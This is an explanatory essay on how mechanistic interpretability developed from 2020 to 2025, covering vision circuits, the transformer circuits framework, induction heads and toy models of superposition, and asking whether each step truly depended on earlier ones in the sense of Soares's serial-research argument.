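# Serial dependence in the development of mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2025

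## What it means for one research step to require another

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. It took its present shape between 2020 and 2025, as a fairly small group of researchers moved from image-recognition models to the large language models behind chatbots. Each of their main results built openly on earlier ones, but the earlier results may not all have been needed before work on the later ones could usefully start. Whether they were needed matters for deciding when to begin research on AI safety. Some of that research could begin early and go slowly, or begin late with a great deal of money, but a late start works only if money can make up for the lost years.

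### Neural networks and the attempt to read them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons, small units that each produce a single number. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input:

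a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the activation function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0 has an activation of 2 when the inputs are 3 and 4. When the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with each new input.

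Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers write that procedure and choose the number and size of the layers, but they don't write the weights or assign each neuron a job. The finished network may label photographs or complete sentences very well even though its developers can't explain how.

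Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks work. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every weight and activation exactly, but they do not know what the numbers mean. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a sentence. The activations of a layer of 1,000 neurons define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in that space. They also look for circuits, which are sets of features or components, with the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of a model. He added that AI as a whole was further along than interpretability and was advancing very quickly.

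The work from 2020 to 2025 had five main steps. In 2020 a team at OpenAI described features and circuits inside a network that classifies photographs. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic worked out how to decompose small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers set out a theory of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. In 2023 two groups separated such overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

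### Soares's toy model

The argument for worrying about the order of research steps predates most of this work. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made it in numerical terms in 2022. He was writing about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and he took as his deadline the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

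Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. (He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year chunks, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

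The four long chunks can run at the same time, with one person on each, so together they take 25 years rather than the century they would take one after another. Two people cannot share a chunk and finish it in twelve and a half years. The whole project therefore takes as long as its slowest chunk, 25 years, and 184 people are enough to reach that minimum.

If AGI is 26 years away and everyone starts at once, the work finishes with a year to spare. If something then brings AGI forward to 24 years away, the parallel work can still finish over 19 years early, but all four 25-year chunks finish a year late. Hiring ten thousand more researchers does not help, because none of them can shorten a 25-year chunk. The serial work is only a tenth of the labor in this example, but it determines how long the whole project takes. A project that starts ten years before the deadline would finish 15 years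 late, whatever its budget.

Soares was arguing against researchers who justified making AI more capable by saying that their work advanced alignment even more. In his view, they were giving up serial time, which was the bottleneck, to gain parallel labor. He called the model a toy and said his real picture was more complicated.

A reader commenting on the post restated the argument so that alignment has three parts, each of which can start only when the one before is complete and needs at least five years, however many people work on it. The minimum is therefore 15 years. A project that cuts the current part from eight years to seven looks like progress, but it makes success impossible if it also shortens the deadline from 16 years to 14. In Soares's version the delay arises within each part, as in a single long train of thought, whereas in the reader's version it comes from the order of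 the parts. The history of mechanistic interpretability, with its five steps a year or two apart, could at most be an example of the reader's version.

Neither idea was new in 2022. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI means friendly AI), wrote of the "serial research depth" that safe AI would require. He expected safe AI to depend more on mathematics and insight, and unsafe AI to be easier to assemble from many separately made pieces, so slower economic growth might improve the odds of safe AI. Software managers had known the general problem for decades. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, observed that bearing a child takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned", and thought many programming tasks were similar because debugging is sequential. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints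 could delay a technological singularity*, applies the point to automated research, where several rounds of designing and testing an improvement take time however many researchers there are. It remains disputed whether safety research is especially prone to this problem.

### Where interpretability falls

Soares's classification of research puts interpretability in both the parallel and the serial category. His clearest example of parallel work was "AI psychologizing". Given comprehensible artificial minds and good transparency tools, he thought, many people could study such a mind at once and come to understand what it is thinking. His clearest example of serial work was theory, particularly finding the right concepts for thinking about minds at all. He placed most alignment research at the time somewhere in between. His rule of thumb was that observing the behavior of existing systems parallelizes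 well, while work that depends on a good conceptual framework does not.

He based the second half of the rule on his reading of the history of technical fields. He thought they often develop around subtly wrong framings. A new generation then learns the tools built on those framings, sees the problem from another angle and replaces the framings. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubted that anyone could fit them into five years, however important the field had become by then.

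Many observers can work in parallel only once they have the tools they need. Soares doubted that this would happen in practice, and he did not say in the post how serial the toolmaking would be. One commenter read him as holding that work like Anthropic's on transformer circuits mostly speeds up parallel research, and replied that parts of interpretability arguably have to happen in series. The commenter's examples were finding out how best to interpret transformers, building up knowledge of how to formalize interpretability, and SoLU, a 2022 Anthropic result in which a different activation function made more of a language model's neurons easy to interpret.

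This suggestion came from a comment thread and included no dates or counterexamples. But it is specific enough to check against what happened, unlike the toy model's 25 years.

### The critical path

Project managers typically use the critical path to identify which tasks can delay a whole project. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its *Ten Best Practices* for schedules, defines this as "the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities". It determines the earliest date on which the project can finish. Tasks off the path have slack, or float, which means they can be delayed by some amount without changing that date.

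Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a study of a new model, and has four tasks to do.

| Task | Duration | Needs | Earliest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Train the model | 6 months | nothing | month 0 | none |
| B. Write the analysis software | 2 months | nothing | month 0 | 4 months |
| C. Analyze the model | 3 months | A and B | month 6 | none |
| D. Write the paper | 1 month | C | month 9 | none |

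The four durations add up to twelve months, but A and B can run at the same time, so the study takes ten. The critical path is A, C, D. Adding programmers to B would not shorten the study, because the software is already finished before the model. Adding computing power to A would, but only up to a point. If training falls from six months to three, the study takes seven months. If training falls to one month, the study takes six months rather than five, because the software then takes longer than the training. In Soares's example, the 25-year chunks form the critical path, and the five-year chunks have 20 years of slack.

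Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) objected to the habit of deciding the order of tasks, their durations and their dates all at once. They separated the question of which tasks depend on which from the question of when each should happen.

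That separation is useful when looking back at research, because publication dates are easy to find but don't establish which papers depended on others. A paper from 2022 did not necessarily have to wait for one from 2021. Builders face the same difficulty when they reconstruct the critical path of a finished project to decide who caused a delay. The technique drew criticism in a 2007 Scottish case, *City Inn v Shepherd Construction*, because it is easy to make a mistake that invalidates the whole analysis. Reconstructing dependencies is harder in research, since nobody drew up a schedule beforehand.

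### Three tests, and two kinds of need

Three questions help to tell a real dependency from mere succession.

**Did the later work use the earlier result in its technical content?** The evidence would be an equation, a definition the method relies on, a dataset, a trained component or software from the earlier work. A citation in the introduction is weak evidence, since researchers also cite work for context and out of courtesy. A rough check is whether one could still write down the later method and run it without the earlier result.

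One way to test whether a later result required an earlier one is to look for someone who reached the later result without it. A single clear case shows that the earlier result was not strictly necessary, although it may still have made the work quicker. Finding no such case is much weaker evidence that the earlier result was necessary, because everyone in a small field may have taken the same route without looking for another.

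Research can be delayed by the wait for external inputs, such as a model architecture, computing power or models that outsiders may study. The commenter who answered Soares said that the patterns small networks learn from images of handwritten digits are not interpretable, while those in deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mostly are. Someone who wanted to interpret vision models therefore had to wait until suitable ones existed. A team that starts late may avoid such delays altogether because the models and computers already exist by then, even though the delays look like serial dependence on a timeline.

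The answers can still leave a case unclear, because "needed" has two senses. The need is technical when the later method fails without the earlier result, and motivational when the method would have worked anyway but nobody would have tried it. The discovery of Neptune shows both. Urbain Le Verrier had a technical need for Newton's law of gravitation, which he used to calculate the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found the planet close to that position from Berlin in 1846. His need for the calculation was motivational, because his telescope would have shown Neptune just as well the year before, but he would have had no reason to look there. Galileo had even drawn Neptune in his notebooks in the winter of 1612–13, but he took it for a star.

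Technical and motivational needs affect a late, well-funded effort very differently. Money cannot remove a technical need, though it may shorten the work of meeting it. A motivational need is easier to overcome, because a funder with enough staff can pay people to try ten unpromising ideas at once without waiting for a theory to single out the good one. This works less well when there are too many possibilities to try. An astronomer told only to look for a new planet somewhere in the sky, for example, might have searched for years. An early result that narrows the search can therefore save a great deal of time, even when nothing in the later method depends on it.

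## 2020 to 2022: circuits in vision models, then in transformers

Mechanistic interpretability began with InceptionV1, a neural network from 2014 that classifies images. In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, started trying to explain its individual neurons by reading their weights. Several colleagues took up the work, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out what they had learned from thousands of hours of studying neurons.

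### Curves, windows and wheels

The essay claims that features, meaning directions in a layer's activations, are the fundamental units of neural networks. It also claims that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks, which is known as universality. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept his claim that cells are the units of living things, but his account of how cells form was badly wrong.

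In practice the team mostly studied single neurons. Their most thorough example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the team used feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this reliably produced pictures of curves. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the activation, so the test shows that curves cause the neuron to fire. It doesn't rule out other causes, so the team also collected the ImageNet photographs that produced the highest activations. These showed curves in the expected orientation, while photographs with middling activations showed less perfect curves. Artificial drawings of curves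 gave the same result, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the team rotated a photograph, one detector's activation gradually fell while the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose.

The rest of the evidence came from the weights. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors, over a five-by-five grid of positions in the image. The large positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. At each point along it, a short piece of curve in the matching orientation raises the neuron's activation, and a piece in the opposite orientation lowers it. The next layer combines curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The team also built replacement neurons by setting all the weights by hand, following their account of how curve detection works, and these neurons behaved much like the trained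 ones. This was a demanding test, because a mistaken account would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

A neuron deeper in the network detects cars, and its weights are just as easy to interpret. They are positive for window detectors in the upper part of the image area it covers and for wheel detectors in the lower part, so it activates most strongly when windows appear above wheels.

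The evidence for universality was much weaker. The team had seen curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, along with neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. They described this evidence as anecdotal and said they hadn't yet put enough work into comparing networks.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons were hard to analyze this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization of this neuron produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons like this make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

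The car detector suggested how such neurons arise. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in one neuron. They named this superposition. They argued that the network could separate cars from dogs, since it had already isolated cars in one neuron, and thought that it mixed them to save neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover which of them is in the picture, as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. An n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. The 2022 theory of superposition developed this explanation, and researchers challenged it in 2026.

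Mixed neurons were a problem even in the search for curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron search had missed.

### A transformer as a sum of paths

By 2021 Olah had moved to Anthropic, and the networks of most interest were language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Transformers, the networks that do this, contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and process each token separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, alternates between the two kinds and has 96 layers.

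Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with much smaller models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They trained transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and tried to explain them completely.

Their account starts with the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) that a transformer keeps for each token in the text. The vector begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds the result of its computation back in. At the end, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can follow each contribution to it separately.

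An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, typically 12 in these models. Programmers usually describe a head with four matrices (tables of weights), called query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). Elhage and colleagues regrouped them into two pairs with separate functions.

The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks. It compares the current token with itself and with every earlier one and gives each pair a score. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If x stands for the vectors of all the tokens, the full set of weights, or attention pattern, is

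A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Only their product matters, so a single matrix, W_OV, can replace them. The OV circuit is separate enough from the circuit that sets the attention patterns that a researcher can run the model once, record the patterns, and run it again with them frozen. In the second run, the next-token scores depend linearly on the input tokens.

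With this in place, one can write a whole attention-only transformer as a formula. Let W_E be the matrix that encodes tokens as vectors and W_U the matrix that turns the final vectors into scores. A model with no layers at all is just W_U W_E. A layer of attention heads inserts a sum in the middle, namely the unchanged stream plus the output of each head. Multiplying out that sum works in the same way as turning u(1 + a + b)e into ue + uae + ube, and it gives

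T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The factor to the left of each ⊗ acts between positions in the text, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position. Id means that nothing moves between positions, and Σ_h adds one term for each head h. Each term is a path from an input token to a prediction, and researchers can study each path separately.

The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. In "keep … in mind", the QK circuit makes the token "in" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the score of "mind".

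This separation causes mistakes that the formula explains. Because the OV circuit acts on "keep" alone, regardless of which token is attending to it, a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team frequently found errors of this kind in the weights.

In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mostly copying, meaning that they made tokens from earlier in the text more likely to occur again. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the multiplied-out OV matrix of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, in that they fully understood the algorithm but it contained far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

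### The induction head

Heads in a second attention layer can read what the first layer's heads have written into the stream. In the two-layer models, this mostly served to form induction heads, which Olah had discovered and the team named. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A. The model has to use the token before B to find it. A head with access only to the tokens themselves could find the earlier A, but nothing about B shows that it came after A. Two heads in successive layers solve this problem together.

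| Position | Token | Copied in by the first-layer head | Matches the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

At every position, the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward. Position 2 now encodes that its token is B and that A came before it. At position 4, the second-layer head compares the current token, A, with the previous-token identity copied to each position. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies that position's token, B, into the prediction. When there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

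The rule works for any A and B, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together could not help, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. In every induction head, the weights that match tokens and the weights that copy them also had the expected form, according to the team's numerical test.

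A bug in the team's software hid some of the connections between heads in one of the paper's diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction didn't change the main mechanism, but it showed that even a two-layer model was more complicated than it had first seemed.

This analysis left out MLP layers, although they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The researchers gave two reasons. The first was that attention heads posed problems the vision work had never faced, and the mathematics was cleanest in attention-only models. The second was that they had had much less success with MLP layers. An MLP layer can't be multiplied out into separate paths because of its activation function, so they expected to have to work out what each neuron means, as in the vision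 work. They found this much harder than in InceptionV1, except for some neurons very early in the model, which often responded to clusters of similar phrases. They later said that they had suspected superposition.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads, a mechanism found in two-layer models, were also central to the models people use. In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions as it processes more of a text. They measured it by how much lower the model's prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of this improvement in transformers of every size.

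"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) examined 34 transformers at different points in training. Some were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and others were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights and other trained numbers). Reading the weights directly was impractical in the larger models, so the paper defined an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head has to attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score.

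In-context learning appeared suddenly in every model with more than one layer. Before a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, its error, measured in nats, was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the difference had grown to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. At that difference, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot contain induction heads, showed no such sudden improvement.

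Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team changed the architecture. In the "smeared key" model, each head can compare the current token with a blend of an earlier token and the one before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this change did make the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing a component from a trained model and measuring how much worse it performs. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They had no ablations for the full-scale models and had saved versions of these from only 14 or 15 points in training, so changes that appeared at the same time were weaker evidence of a connection. In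 the largest model, they looked at individual heads and found that some that copied random sequences also performed more abstract tasks, such as attending to the matching word in a French or German translation. They rated the strength of their own evidence as follows:

| | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
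| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The most worrying alternative explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was that large models might acquire many kinds of cooperating heads at the same moment, with induction heads only the most visible. The paper's evidence for large models does not rule this out, and the sudden jump also remained puzzling. A 2024 follow-up, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, examined why models form several induction heads and why they appear all at once.

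The 2022 study depended on the 2021 paper more than its methods alone suggest. Anyone who knew that induction heads existed could have run the ablations and the test on random tokens without the earlier mathematics. The smeared-key experiment, however, makes sense only if one also knows that the mechanism requires information about the preceding token. This is a technical need by the standard used here, though it caused little delay. The papers came out 11 weeks apart, and the first announced the second, so the same team must have been working on both at once.

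### The researchers who were there first

Others had been studying the internals of language models for years. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a community of language researchers who were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, at first mostly of recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics added a track on the subject to its main conference.

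Much of this community's work looks like mechanistic interpretability under another name. By 2019 several groups had found attention heads that tracked grammatical relations in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and in similar models, and some had supported this with causal tests. Others had linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or particular words, often checking the result by intervening on the neuron. Many groups trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. They had also learned to distrust probe results, because without proper controls some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

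Olah had introduced the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from most interpretability research in computer vision at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. Studying circuits was a real departure from that research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it was much closer to what language researchers were already doing. Language researchers and the newcomers rarely met, partly because the newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. When the two groups did begin to meet, language researchers complained in public that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. One example is activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input to see what changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already used it on neural networks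 in 2020.

The newcomers replied that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight than the established methods, according to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The induction head is their best example. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they were following earlier studies of attention heads, but said that those studies had described attention patterns, whereas they wanted to explain the computation from beginning to end. An induction head's attention pattern shows that it finds the right token but not how, because that depends on another head one layer earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the older community, accept that explaining how pairs of heads interact went beyond existing work on single heads, and say that it excited their colleagues.

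### What the transformer work took from the vision work

The aim clearly carried over. In a summary quoted in *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the new project, the team asked whether transformers could be turned back into readable programs and wrote, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." (*Distill* was the online journal that published *Zoom In*.) The habit of reading weights directly and the interest in interactive diagrams also carried over, but only one of *Zoom In*'s six authors, Olah, is also an author of the 2021 paper.

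The formula for the one-layer transformer could be derived without any results from the vision work, because it follows from the transformer's design and ordinary matrix algebra. No neuron, dataset or trained component from InceptionV1 appears in it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking for language models, because attention heads were unlike anything in the vision networks. The closest thing to a technical dependence is a principle from the vision work that weights are meaningful only when connected to something understandable. In vision that meant connecting them to neurons whose meaning was already known, and in the small transformers it meant multiplying weight matrices together until the result related tokens to tokens.

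The transformer framework did not strictly require *Zoom In*, since other researchers had come close to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* says that most of its mathematical observations were not new, and that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum of paths while studying what attention networks can express. In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, had used the additive structure of the residual stream to watch a model's prediction take shape from layer to layer. There is no equally clear case for the induction head. Language researchers had the models, the skills and several years' start, and had described many single heads, but Olah's team found the mechanism that links two heads. The language researchers may have lacked the goal of a complete explanation, which Olah brought from vision. This is only weak evidence for that, since they had other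 questions and little reason to train models without MLP layers.

The idea of treating a transformer as a program did not have to come from vision research, because it also came out of the study of formal languages at about the same time. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. They started from the program, whereas Olah's team started from the trained network. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) describes a modified transformer that researchers can train in the normal way and then convert automatically into a readable program. The paper presents this as an alternative to reverse engineering by hand, which it describes as laborious and incomplete. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) reports that trained transformers can now be rewritten as short programs in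 a dialect of RASP, at least for small models and simple tasks. This approach took longer to reach trained networks, and by then the researchers using it could also draw on the circuits work.

The 2021 work also required the transformer, which dates from 2017, and trained models to study, neither of which earlier interpretability research could have supplied. Elhage and colleagues credited most of Anthropic's technical staff with helping to build the systems that trained their models, and named Garcon, a program that gives access to the inside of a model of any size, as their crucial piece of software. The models in the paper are tiny, however, and a well-equipped laboratory could probably have trained them in 2018, two years before *Zoom In* came out. Experiments on large models also informed the team's thinking, and those could not have been done as early.

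On this evidence, researchers needed *Zoom In* mainly for motivation. The three tests account poorly for skill. Olah developed the basic ideas of the framework and discovered induction heads after about three years of reading the weights of vision models, and it is impossible to say how long someone without that practice would have taken.

The researchers needed the vision method only for the MLP layers, where they expected to have to interpret neurons one at a time, as they had in InceptionV1. The method mostly failed there, seemingly because single neurons responded to unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron had.

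## 2022: the theory of superposition

The 2021 method for transformers did not extend to the MLP layers, where typical neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this "a major blocker" in *Softmax Linear Units*. In their blinded test, people who looked briefly at neurons from standard transformers found a clear explanation for only 35% of them.

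The team's new activation function, SoLU, favors features that each have their own neuron. It leaves the values (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. On its own, the function made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the activations restored the performance and still left 60% of neurons explainable, but the team suspected that this step also brought back some features spread over many neurons. These results are roughly what one would expect if networks benefit from mixing features, and the team counted them as moderate evidence for superposition, which researchers had been treating as the default explanation with little to support it.

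### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can simply count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Three months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features themselves. Their input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

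h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Its i-th column, Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The set-up copies three things that the researchers believed about real data. Most features are absent most of the time (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King), there are more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

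A model with two dimensions and five features of varying importance represented more of the features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, the model represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

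The dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures the interference between two features, meaning how much feature i adds to the output for feature j. For directions of length 1 it is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbors in the pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If feature 1 alone is present at full strength and the biases are zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are

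1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes both negative numbers, leaving two weak false signals with a total squared error of 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without the ReLU, the error would be 1.5. The same calculation for the other arrangements shows why the ReLU matters so much, when averaged over the five features and treating them as equally important.

| Arrangement | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
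|---|---|---|
| Two features perpendicular, three dropped | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Pentagon | 1.5 | 0.19 |

A linear model, which has no ReLU, therefore does best by keeping two features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is present, and the pentagon does slightly better than keeping only two features. Trained models improve on the pentagon by adding a small negative bias, which removes the weak false signals, and making the directions slightly longer to compensate.

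The pentagon works badly when several features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, their directions add up to a vector in exactly the direction of feature 2. The outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the largest output is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five features are at full strength, they cancel out and every output is zero. At 90% sparsity, though, only 8% of inputs have two or more features present, while 33% have exactly one.

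### Sharp transitions

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model always represented the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same on dense data, but as the features became sparser, it began to represent more of them. At first, only the less important features shared dimensions, while the most important ones kept their own. On the sparsest data, every feature shared its dimensions with others. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

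"Toy Models of Superposition" examines when a feature enters superposition, using a model with two features and one dimension. The model can drop either feature, W = [1, 0] or [0, 1], or store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. The experiment varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. A map of the results has three regions, one for each solution, and the best weights mostly jump from one solution to another at the borders. The paper compares this to a phase change, like water freezing.

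The jump is easy to calculate when both features are equally important and each is present with probability p. If the model drops one feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, and the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, errors arise only when both are present, and the expected error is p²/3. Dropping a feature is better when p is above 4/7, or about 57%, and superposition is better below that. No intermediate weights do better than both options, so the best weights switch abruptly even when p changes smoothly.

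In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the model without biases. He found that one of the transitions is continuous rather than sharp, and that when both features are common and important, the model can also blur them together by giving them similar weights.

### Pentagons, pairs and tetrahedra

The arrangements turned out to be surprisingly regular. The team defined the share of a dimension that a feature receives as

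Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. A feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores gathered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 1/2 for opposite pairs, instead of spreading out evenly. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other settle on the surface of a sphere.

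Elhage and colleagues thought that some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and probably reflected the toy model more than real networks. Features in real data also occur together or exclude each other, which distorts the shapes. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together took perpendicular directions where possible, while features that never did took opposite directions. This makes sense, since an opposite pair fails only when both features are present.

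Superposition also made the models more vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs, because small changes to many minor features can add up, through interference, to a large error in an important one. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Computing with too few neurons

So far the model only stored features, and it had no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating h, and W to match, leaves the output unchanged, so no single coordinate of h is special. An activation function on the hidden layer removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. In real networks, this favors features that line up with neurons.

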